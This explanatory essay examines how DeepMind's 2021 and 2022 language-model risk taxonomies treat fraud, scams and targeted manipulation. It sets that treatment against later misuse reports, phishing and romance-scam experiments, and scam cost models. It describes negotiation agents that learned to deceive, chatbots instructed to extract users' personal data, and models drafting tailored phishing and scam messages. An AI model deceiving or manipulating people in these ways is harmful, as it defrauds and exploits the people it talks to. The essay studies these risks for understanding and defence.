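# Fraud, Scams and Targeted Manipulation in Weidinger et al.'s Taxonomies of Language Model Risks

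## What the two papers say about fraud and where they put it

A language model learns to predict text and can therefore write it. Fraud by email, text message or chat also depends largely on writing, because someone has to compose the words that lead a stranger to hand over money or a password. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, were early to examine how language models might help people cheat others. They published their analysis as a long report in December 2021 and a shorter conference paper in June 2022. Both list 21 risks and cover fraud, scams, impersonation and targeted manipulation in a single entry. Targeted manipulation means influencing a particular person or group with messages fitted to them, against their interests or without their knowledge.

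Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) to help laboratories make responsible decisions, inform public debate and guide the people working on remedies. DeepMind released the report on the same day as a technical paper on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, *Language modelling at scale*, 2021). Six months later, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues condensed the material into *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The same 23 people wrote both papers.

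The team began the report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The models they had evidence about were GPT-2, GPT-3, T5 and Gopher, and few people outside research had direct access to such models. So the team was mostly anticipating risks. They held workshops inside DeepMind to think up what could go wrong, then searched the literature for gaps. They left the benefits of language models to other work, so they did not judge whether the technology is worth having.

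The 21 risks fall into six areas, which the 2021 report names as follows:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- automation, access and environmental harms

Each risk is also labeled "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if nobody has yet seen it in them but the authors judged it likely enough to merit attention. In 2021, eleven risks were observed and ten were anticipated, and malicious uses was the only area in which every risk was anticipated.

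Both papers cover only fraud carried out through text. They exclude risks from multimodal systems, which combine language with images, sound or other kinds of data, because Weidinger and colleagues thought such systems needed their own assessments. Scams that use a cloned voice on a phone call or a faked face on a video call are therefore excluded, even if they closely resemble a text scam that is included.

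### The fraud entry of 2021

Both versions define malicious uses as those in which somebody intentionally uses the model to cause harm. This intent separates them from misinformation, where a model produces falsehoods that nobody wanted. Malicious uses include fraud, disinformation, malicious code, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. Weidinger et al. caution that it is hard to foresee every malicious use of a general tool, and that a language model alone may not be enough for a criminal, who might also need software built around it.

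The fraud entry opens with an invented example. A user tells the model to start a personalised email exchange with a named person while pretending to be a family member, in order to get that person's bank details. The model writes a chatty note to "Susan" about Chris's upcoming birthday, suggesting that everyone could chip in for tickets to see a band he likes, which seems to be playing at Crystal Palace in July. This first message doesn't mention a bank account, and anyone who read it without the instruction would take it for an ordinary family email.

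Below the example, Weidinger et al. label the risk "anticipated", with the standard wording that "further analysis is needed" to establish how likely it is and in what circumstances it matters. They argue that language models may make scam emails more effective, though perhaps not cheaper to send, since sending them already costs very little. A model could produce personal and compelling text in bulk or keep up a conversation with a victim over several rounds, which could also save the scammer labour. Someone could also train a model further on a person's past messages and have it write as that person, for instance to ask a relative for money. Weidinger et al. also discuss personal simulation, in which a model of one individual is used to imitate that person or predict how they will respond. A manipulator could use such a model to test messages before sending them, and they mention election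 campaigns as a possible customer.

Oddly, the entry adds that people might also pass off a model's output as their own work, "for example, to cheat on an exam". Its later examples include 120 fake, computer-generated research papers that the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew in 2014. Neither case has much in common with the example of Susan's bank account. A student who submits a machine-written essay deceives an examiner, but no one has targeted the examiner personally or written anything to exploit their trust in a relative.

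The scammer posing as a relative, the cheating student and the fake scientist all misrepresent who wrote a text. Targeted manipulation doesn't require this. A campaign can send a voter an entirely true message under its own name, tailored to that voter's anxieties, and the worry about manipulation would still apply. The entry therefore covers two concerns, false authorship and finely targeted persuasion, which overlap in the personalised scam.

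The entry's inconsistent naming reflects this. Its heading in the body of the 2021 report is "Facilitating fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation", but the overview table of all 21 risks calls it "Facilitating fraud and impersonation scams", which leaves out manipulation. A cross-reference elsewhere combines the two. The difference matters because the reader's guide recommends the overview table to anyone with only one minute to spare. Such a reader would think the entry concerned only crime and would miss the part about political persuasion.

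The evidence behind the entry is thin, as the report's own table of references shows. The table lists two sources for this risk. Lewis et al. (2017) trained small models to negotiate in natural language, and Van Noorden (2014) is the news story about the withdrawn papers. Neither concerns email scams or the large models that the report is about, so "anticipated" was the right label. The case for the fraud category rested on reasoning about what scammers do and what language models can do, with almost no evidence yet about scammers using language models.

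### What changed in 2022

The conference paper cuts the fraud entry to one four-sentence paragraph with no citations.

| Element | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation" | "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" |
| Label | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Invented example | Model poses as a relative to get bank details | None |
| Personalised scam emails | Yes | Yes |
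| Conversation over several rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning about the scammer's costs | Yes | No |
| Impersonation from a person's past messages | Yes, to ask for money or personal details | Yes, for identity theft |
| Personal simulation | Yes | No |
| Political microtargeting | Yes | No |
| Exam cheating | Yes | Yes |
| Fake research papers | Yes | No |
| Difficulty of telling intent | In the fraud entry | In the disinformation entry |

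Much of the shortening in 2022 comes from labelling the risk as anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues decided that year to treat observed risks in detail, with evidence and remedies for each, and to cover anticipated ones in less detail. Still, it is odd that they kept exam cheating and cut personal simulation. Simulation and microtargeting made up the whole argument about manipulation. With both gone, the 2022 heading still mentions targeted manipulation, but the paragraph under it no longer explains it.

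Disinformation went the other way. In 2021 it was an anticipated risk, like everything else in malicious uses, and in 2022 it became the only observed risk in that area. The 2022 paper supports this with demonstrations rather than a real propaganda campaign. It cites experiments in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind, and a college student who showed that GPT-3 could write a compelling fake blog post. Both were already in the 2021 report. The 2022 paper also cites a newer technical paper on steering models towards propaganda, but the classification seems to have changed mainly because the authors judged the existing demonstrations differently.

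For disinformation, "observed" meant that people had shown a language model producing the dangerous text convincingly. It did not require measured harm to the public. A comparable demonstration with scam emails would presumably have moved fraud from "anticipated" to "observed", but in 2022 the authors cited none. The labels therefore don't imply that language-model fraud was remote or that language-model propaganda was widespread. The authors said they expected more of the anticipated risks to become observed over time.

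### The boundary with human-computer interaction harms

Manipulation also appears under human-computer interaction, the area covering harms to people who talk with a conversational agent, a language model set up for dialogue. In a mild example from the 2021 paper, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the agent replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. Weidinger and colleagues worried that people disclose thoughts and emotions in such exchanges that would otherwise be hard to learn, and that an agent might steer them into disclosing more by framing a topic or choosing what to talk about. The 2022 paper gives nudging, deception and manipulation a separate entry in this area, classed as an anticipated risk. It cites the negotiation study by Lewis et al. only here, whereas the 2021 paper had also used it as evidence for fraud.

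In principle, the fraud category covers cases where a third party uses the model as a tool against someone else, who may not know a model is involved. In the human-computer interaction category, the person harmed is the user, and the agent itself does the nudging, possibly without anyone having planned it. The agents in the negotiation study, for example, learned to deceive because it helped them reach their goals.

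But this combines two separate tests, whether a human intends the harm and whether the victim is the model's user, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 502 people in which some of the chatbots had instructions to get personal information from their users. Those chatbots obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) gives the figure as up to 12.5 times more.

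A chatbot like that is a malicious use if classified by intent, and the 2021 abstract includes product developers among the people who might use a model to cause harm. But its mechanism is almost exactly the one described in the human-computer interaction entry, where a user confides in an agent and the agent exploits that trust. The authors partly acknowledged the overlap in 2021 when they referred readers of the fraud entry to the human-computer interaction entry for more on extracting private information.

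European regulators set a different boundary. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) announced the European Commission's interpretation of the bans in the EU's AI Act. As the law firm Freshfields summarises them, the guidelines cover deceptive techniques with the "objective or effect" of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour, so lack of intent alone does not exempt a company. The example is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative in a synthetic voice, which another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), connects directly with scams. This is the same con as in the DeepMind example, but it uses speech, which DeepMind left out.

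So intent does not separate the two areas cleanly. It distinguishes a criminal with a mailing list from a badly designed companion app, but it fails when a criminal runs the app. This matters in practice because the two areas come with different remedies. For human-computer interaction, Weidinger et al. recommend careful product design, which is sensible advice for an honest company but useless when the designer is the one exploiting users.

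### Remedies, and the trouble with reading intent

The main remedy for malicious uses is control over who gets the model. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues recommended responsible publication norms, regulation, and "obstructing access to the LM for those who want to cause harm". They also thought that detecting fraudulent machine-written text might require new anti-scam tools. The summary table in the 2022 paper has one line for the whole area, which is to limit access and monitor use. Limiting access was a more natural proposal when, as Weidinger and colleagues noted, only a few research groups and application developers had access to the raw models. They also expected malicious uses to spread as access widened, so the remedy would become less effective as the need for it grew.

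Detection has a different weakness, because showing that a machine wrote a message is poor evidence of fraud once honest people use language models for their own correspondence. In the 2022 paper's entry on disinformation, Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that the best detector of text by Grover, a model that generates fake news, was Grover itself. A detector of that kind can at most show that a machine wrote the text.

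A company that monitors how its model is used can see the request as well as the output. But the request may not reveal the user's intent, a difficulty that Weidinger et al. conceded and did not solve. The same request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist could come from someone writing a parody or someone preparing a scam. Their opening example is easy to police only because the user states the plan to get bank details. A careful scammer would leave that out and ask only for a friendly email to Susan about a birthday.

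The 2022 version moved this problem to the disinformation entry and stated it more precisely. It said that telling harmful use from harmless use may require knowing the user's intentions, and that finding these out may be impractical or may itself threaten privacy. With Susan's email, a company would have to find out whether the person at the keyboard is her relative, and do the same check on everyone else who wanted help with a family message.

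## How automated conversation was expected to make scams cheaper

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make scams cheaper by automating replies to potential victims. Having a model draft the first email would save little, whether the scammer writes to one person or sends mass email, which was already cheap. They wrote that most scams open with an automated message and switch to a human once a victim starts to interact. If a model could also handle the first few exchanges, it could identify the "gullible respondents", and the scammer would pay people to talk only to them.

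A year earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI had made a different argument in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They listed spam, phishing and fraudulent essays among the likely misuses. They observed that many of these depend on people who can write well enough, and that a model that writes well removes that limit. They still expected a human to stay involved, because a bot that makes sense 99% of the time needs someone to catch the other 1%, which restricts how far the operation can grow.

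The shortage of good writers is a small problem for mass email scams, because scammers can send one good template to a million people. It matters more when they reply to each victim individually or barely know the victim's language. The DeepMind argument applies even to scammers who write well, because their time is also limited.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a scammer sends a million emails for $100 and gets 1,000 replies. Ten of those people would eventually pay $2,000 each, but the scammer doesn't know which ten. Each conversation costs $25 in human labour. Talking to all 1,000 people brings in $20,000, but the emails and labour cost $25,100, so the scam loses $5,100.

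Now suppose a model handles the first exchanges at $0.10 per reply. It forwards eight of the ten payers to a human, and wrongly forwards 10% of the other 990 people. That leaves 107 human conversations, which cost $2,675. The scammer takes in $16,000 and keeps $13,125 after paying for the conversations, the emails and the model. Using the model makes the failing scam profitable, even though it screens out two people who would have paid.

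In general terms:

profit = R × [d·t·V − (d·t + (1 − d)·f)·h − m] − S

R is the number of replies, d the share of repliers who would pay, and V what each of them pays. The model passes a share t of the payers and a share f of everyone else to a human. Each human conversation costs h, the model costs m per reply, and sending the emails costs S. Without a model, t and f are both 1 and m is zero.

| Change to the example | Profit without a model | Profit with a model |
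|---|---|---|
| None | −$5,100 | $13,125 |
| Model costs $1 per reply | −$5,100 | $12,225 |
| Model passes on 20% of non-payers | −$5,100 | $10,650 |
| Model passes on only 4 of the 10 payers | −$5,100 | $5,225 |
| Human conversation costs $5 | $14,900 | $15,265 |
| Human conversation costs $2 | $17,900 | $15,586 |

The price of the model hardly affects the result. Its mistakes matter more, especially dropping a payer, which costs the scammer $1,975, while passing on a non-payer wastes $25. But the assumed cost of human labour determines whether the model is worth using at all. At $25 a conversation, the model improves the result by $18,225. At $5 it adds only $365, and below about $4.60 the scammer does better without it, because the two lost victims were worth more than the wages saved.

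### The screen that scammers already had

Scammers were sorting respondents long before language models existed. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers would name a country that many people associate with scams. On one website that catalogued scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% mentioned another West African country.

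Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the absurdity was useful to the scammer. The email is nearly free to send, and the expensive work begins when someone answers. Weidinger and colleagues later assumed the same division of costs. A ridiculous story puts off almost everyone who would eventually have seen through the scam. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but the scammer would lose money on all the conversations that ended without a payment.

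Suppose that a successful attempt brings a net gain G and a failed one costs C. Pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only if the share who would pay is greater than C/(G + C). In the invented example, G is $1,975 and C is $25, so the scam loses money unless at least 1.25% of repliers would pay, and only 1% would. If the model does the screening, the scam breaks even at about 0.17%, or one payer in nearly 600 replies.

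Herley also worked out how selective a scammer should be when some people look more promising than others. In one of his examples, 1% of people are good targets and a success is worth nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the good targets and 1.3% of everyone else. If each attempt cost an eleventh as much, the same formula gives about 82% of the good targets and 18% of the rest. Cheap conversation should therefore make scammers less selective. More potential victims would lose money, and many more people who would never pay would get messages. Scammers would also have a reason to drop the absurd story, which made sense only while conversation was expensive.

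Herley suggested that defenders could make a scam unprofitable by sending it many plausible respondents who never pay, as "scam-baiters" do when they string scammers along for fun. That defence weakens if a model answers the first messages, because each scam-baiter then costs the scammer ten cents of computing instead of $25 of labour.

Someone who replies gullibly may still not pay. In Herley's analysis, scammers lost the most on respondents who believed the story for weeks and balked at the last step. A model given only the opening exchanges can identify who is friendly and keeps answering, but these traits may poorly predict who will send money. Scammers could improve the prediction by studying past victims, but Herley pointed out that they have few to study when payers are rare. The whole saving depends on t and f, and Weidinger and colleagues had no measurements of either.

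### Models in real scam conversations

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that comes close to the 2021 scenario. The company's investigators called it "Date Bait". Social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over, with some further automation, and a "mentor" pressed the men to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target and estimated how much money they could extract from him at the end.

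A model started the conversation and people took over to finish it, roughly as Weidinger and colleagues had imagined. But the receptionist's questions sorted men by their tastes, and OpenAI gives no sign that they also tested how gullible the men were. The scammers had already done much of the selection by buying advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thought those advertisements were a key driver of engagement, and described the combination of chatbot and manual prompting as unusual.

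Most of the other cases seem to fit the GPT-3 argument better. In a second Cambodian operation, which offered to recover scam victims' money, the workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages or to write like an American lawyer. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used its models for scripts, translation and talking to victims. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people it banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

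Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found similar misuse. Anthropic (2025) included a romance-scam bot among its case studies, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists scams and fraud as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

These reports show that criminals use language models in scam conversations, but not how often, because a company sees only what happens on its own models and reports only the cases it catches. A gang running a model on its own computers would appear in none of these reports. A rise in published cases could mean more crime or just better detection. Even the size of the known scams is uncertain. The Date Bait workers' messages suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

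### An experiment on trust, and interviews with scammers

The most direct research on automated scam conversations is on romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, then tested in an experiment whether a language model could build trust as the scammers do.

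The analysis covered 22 volunteers, recruited through one author's university and related networks. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing that both were people. One was a human with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a language model with software that timed its messages and kept a record of earlier days' chats. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of volunteers complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

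The result is striking, but the experiment had only 22 participants, and the difference in compliance comes to about six of them. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the model, and some volunteers may have preferred the second. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may be punished for missing a quota. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than sending someone your savings. But the models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both old by late 2026, so a current model would presumably do at least as well.

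The experiment supports a bigger role for the model than Weidinger and colleagues gave it. In their account, the model handles a few exchanges and then a human takes over. A model that can keep someone's trust for a week could replace most of the human conversation, so scammers would have much less need to decide early which targets to drop. But the volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners, so Gressel and colleagues could not learn how well the model would identify which strangers would pay.

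According to the interviews, 87% of the staff at one scam company of about 300 people in Myanmar made first contact with targets and built trust. The remaining 13% covered management, technical work, money laundering and the final extraction of money. Low-level workers already did the screening, which is almost exactly the job a model would do in the 2021 argument. In the first few conversations they had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background and investment experience, and the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts.

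From late 2024 Gressel and colleagues also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages for polishing or translation, or pasted in the chat history and asked for a reply. Using a model to help handle several victims at once was still at the pilot stage. Nobody reported a scam that ran without people, and all the insiders said senior staff took over for the final extraction.

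A worker who copies and pastes from a chatbot still has to be paid, but may get through more conversations. If the chatbot let each worker in the invented example handle twice as many people, the cost of a conversation would fall to $12.50 and the scam would make $7,400, with no screening and no lost payers. Criminals can therefore save money on conversation without automating it in the way that Weidinger and colleagues described.

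### When labour is cheaper than the model

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than running a model through an API, the connection that lets software use it directly. If they were right, the 2021 argument fails for these scams. Screening with a model can't save money, however accurate it is, if a person can hold the whole conversation for less than the model's part would cost.

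The workers cost little because many of them can't leave. Traffickers lure people with offers of ordinary jobs, and the compounds then overcharge them for basic amenities, keep them in debt and threaten them with violence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes users in or around the Cambodian town of Poipet who translated and wrote messages to victims with ChatGPT. The network was still recruiting people to chat, and the users also used ChatGPT to advertise these "chatter" jobs, with flights and meals included. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

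This could change. Models keep getting cheaper, while the cost of a worker includes the building, food, guards and keeping local authorities cooperative. Police can also raid a compound and free the people inside, but a chatbot operation gives them much less to raid. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable for these reasons, although they expect humans to keep handling the final extraction. Their forecast seems plausible for the early conversations. It does not seem to confirm the 2021 argument, however, because that argument assumed scam labour was expensive enough to be worth saving, as it may well have been for a small gang paying ordinary wages.

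### What victims report

Official statistics have begun to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of them as AI-related.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
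| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals take over or imitate business communications to redirect payments. Investment fraud includes most of the money made through romance-baiting. The FBI notes that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

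The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It misses victims who never realised they were talking to a model, and the FBI thinks there are many. It could also include a fraud that merely involved a fake AI company. It covers cloned voices and faked videos too, so nobody can use it to work out the cost of automated text conversation. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report yet.

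The $893 million also doesn't measure how much people lost because of AI. Someone who lost $50,000 to a scammer using ChatGPT might have lost the same amount to a scammer without it. Estimating the added loss would require comparing similar scams with and without a model, which the complaints don't allow. AI-related complaints didn't consistently have higher average losses either. Their average was higher than the overall average for investment fraud, about $145,000 against $119,000, but lower for confidence and romance fraud, about $30,000 against $40,000.

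### Moving the money

The difficulty of collecting money, rather than of conversation, may limit a scam's size. Herley pointed out that criminals steal millions of passwords, but to empty bank accounts they must recruit and manage "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. If a gang has enough mules to handle only five payments a week and a model finds it eight willing victims, the gang would spend less on finding five but couldn't collect from the other three.

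This limit is probably looser than it was in 2012, because victims can now send cryptocurrency directly to the scammer. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. So the large syndicates seem able to move the money, and they also have the cheapest labour. A small gang that pays ordinary wages has more to gain from automated conversation, but if it relies on bank transfers, it may not have enough mules to move the extra money.

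## How personalisation, impersonation and simulation were expected to work

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make scams more convincing as well as cheaper. In 2021 they described three methods without clearly separating them: tailoring text to each victim, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on messages written by someone the victim knows, and testing messages on a simulation of the victim.

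These methods need very different amounts of information. Tailored text needs a few facts, which the victim's employer may have put online. Imitating a relative requires samples of the relative's writing. Simulating the victim requires enough data to predict how they will react to a message they have never seen.

### Emails tailored to one person

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. Spear phishing means writing such an email for one particular recipient. Someone used to have to look the recipient up and think of a plausible story.

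Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a model could research people and write phishing emails tailored to them. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For about half of them, software searched the web, compiled a profile of each person and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email from it. The researchers counted how many people clicked the link in their email.

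| Group | Email | Fitted to | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | A university audience, loosely | 12% |
| Human experts | Written using research on phishing and persuasion | Students and researchers as a group | 54% |
| Automated | Written by the model | Each individual | 54% |
| Automated with human help | Written by the model, checked by a person | Each individual | 56% |

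The model and the human experts tied at 54%, and the 12% figure is for a mediocre spam email. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join research projects in any discipline, so looking up each person brought no more clicks than one good email aimed at students in general. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

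The model's clearer advantage was cost. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person doing the same work by hand for four people, while the automated version cost about four cents in model fees. They assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the median conversion rate in ordinary marketing. At a click rate of 53.8%, an automated email then earns an average of $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136). Subtracting five cents for computing and sending, and nine cents for a minute of the scammer's time at an average Russian wage, leaves $1.58. They estimated that building the software would cost $16,120, so the scammer would break even after about 10,200 emails. At the same wage, 34 minutes of human work costs $3.10 per email, so the scammer would lose money on average.

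Tailoring may therefore matter mostly because it has become cheap enough to do for every target. The profit figures are much less reliable than the click rates. If only 0.6% of clicks led to a payment, breaking even would take about 54,000 emails. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which can be the expensive part of a scam. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same four click rates, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

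In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial on staff at a German university as part of its security training.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

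Czybik and colleagues concluded that tailoring emails with a language model almost triples the click rate, which probably overstates the effect. Only people with information online could get a tailored email, while most people who got a generic one had no such information. Among those who got generic emails, the 600 who did have information online clicked more often than the rest.

| Information available online | Tailored by models | Generic, written by a model | Generic, written by a human |
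|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with information online, tailored emails drew roughly 50% more clicks than the model's generic email and roughly twice as many as the human's generic email. These gains are still large for less than three cents an email, but each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people.

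The human expert had the same kind of public information as the models and spent seven minutes on each person, yet got more than twice as many clicks. It seems to matter a great deal how well the writer uses the facts. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, and a current commercial model would probably do better. The recipients also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks in every group.

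People with the most information online clicked least on the personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and drifted off topic when given longer profiles, so fewer concrete details reached the final email. When given short profiles, the models repeated the few facts they had. The recipients themselves may also explain some of the difference, since people with a large online presence clicked slightly less on the model's generic email too.

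Accuracy matters as well. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 working Americans, using details the participants supplied. The participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one. When GPT-4o was given only their workplace, they said they would click in 31.9% of cases. The rate was 36.4% when their name and job title were added, 36.3% when their responsibilities were also included, and 43.0% with a coworker's name and a shared project as well. Only the last rate was clearly different from the first.

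About a third of the participants' comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because they never wrote any. The comments suggest that a scammer needs details that fit the recipient's job, and that a wrong guess can be worse than leaving the detail out. The percentages come from survey answers, so they don't predict how many people would click at work.

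### Imitating someone the victim knows

Weidinger and colleagues gave no example of a fine-tuned model successfully posing as a victim's relative or colleague. A scammer might not need to fine-tune a model, as their invented email to Susan shows. It sounds like a relative because it mentions a birthday and a band, and a model can write it without samples of the relative's writing.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate someone also requires a collection of their private messages. A scammer who has stolen these messages may have broken into the person's account too, and can then write from the real address. Current models can copy someone's style from a few messages pasted into a prompt, so fine-tuning adds little.

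A scam email may persuade its target by mentioning someone they know, without impersonating that person. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, GPT-4o never wrote as the coworker whose name it had, but it often wrote as a stranger who mentioned that coworker. Participants said they would click on 47.3% of those emails, compared with 35.1% of other emails from a named person and 31.0% of emails from a department. The emails that mentioned the coworker also contained the most other personal detail, so the coworker's name may not explain the whole difference.

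The DeepMind papers covered only text, but the most expensive impersonations have used faces and voices. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. After the call, the employee sent about HK$200 million, roughly $25 million, in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police believed the scammers had made the fakes from existing footage.

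In a text scam, someone who doubts a message can call the supposed sender and expose even a good imitation of their prose. Here the call itself was fake, and it removed the doubts that the written message had raised. The scammers also didn't need private messages, because executives appear in plenty of public video. Weidinger and colleagues assessed only text, so they missed impersonation that makes the victim's most natural check unreliable.

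### Testing messages on a simulated victim

Weidinger and colleagues compared personal simulation to a known attack on neural networks whose workings are hidden. The attacker builds a similar network that they can inspect and test freely, searches for inputs that make it fail, and then tries those inputs on the hidden network. This often works because networks that have learned similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. In the comparison, the simulation stands for the attacker's network and the victim for the hidden one.

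Suppose that p(m) is the real chance that the victim responds as the manipulator wants to message m, and q(m) is the chance that the simulation predicts. The manipulator can't see p, so they send the message with the highest predicted chance:

m* = argmax q(m)

If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the chosen message is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The worst case occurs when the prediction is ε too high for the chosen message and ε too low for the best one. A manipulator whose predictions are accurate to within two percentage points therefore loses at most four points by relying on the simulation, but if the predictions can be off by 30 points, the limit rises to 60, which is too loose to be useful.

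For instance, a simulation of Susan might predict that she will respond to a friendly birthday note 20% of the time and to an urgent plea for money 30% of the time, so the manipulator sends the plea. But Susan always phones her relatives when money comes up, and the simulation doesn't account for this habit because the calls don't appear in her chat history. Her real chance of responding to the plea is 2%, while the birthday note would have worked 18% of the time. Testing thousands of messages doesn't fix this problem and can make it worse, because the highest-scoring message is often one that the simulation badly overrates.

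The comparison with neural networks is also imperfect because a manipulator gets few chances to correct a bad simulation of a person. An attacker can often try many inputs on the real network and use the failures to improve the copy, but a person who receives three strange messages in a row becomes suspicious.

### What the negotiation study tested

As evidence, Weidinger and colleagues cited *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the negotiation study they also used in discussing manipulation by chatbots. They mistakenly described it as using small models "trained on a person's chat history" to predict that person's replies. Lewis and colleagues trained their models on a pool of 5,808 negotiations between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and did not model any individual.

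In each negotiation, two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each had a private list of what the items were worth to them, adding up to ten points, and both got zero if they failed to agree. The trained model could write either side of such a conversation. Lewis and colleagues used this ability for what they called "dialogue rollouts":

1. The model drafts ten possible replies.
2. For each reply, it plays out the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides.
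3. It works out how many points each imagined ending would bring and averages them for each reply.
4. It sends the reply with the highest average.

This is the same choice as m* above, but with expected points instead of the chance of a response. However, the imagined partner is a typical Mechanical Turk negotiator, so the study supports the idea that a model can plan a conversation ahead but provides no evidence that it can simulate Susan.

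The results also show what happens when the simulation is wrong. Lewis and colleagues tested their models on people and on a simulated partner, a model trained only to imitate people. Some of the models had also practised against this partner to raise their scores.

| Model | Points against simulated partner | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
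| With rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With practice and rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Practice and rollouts together raised the model's score by 2.9 points against the simulated partner but didn't raise it against people. The model had learned to repeat its demands until the other side gave in. People often preferred to walk away with nothing, which Lewis and colleagues noted the simulated partner didn't capture well. Rollouts alone raised the score against people by half a point, so a rough simulation has some value if the model doesn't train too much against it.

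### How well models predict individuals

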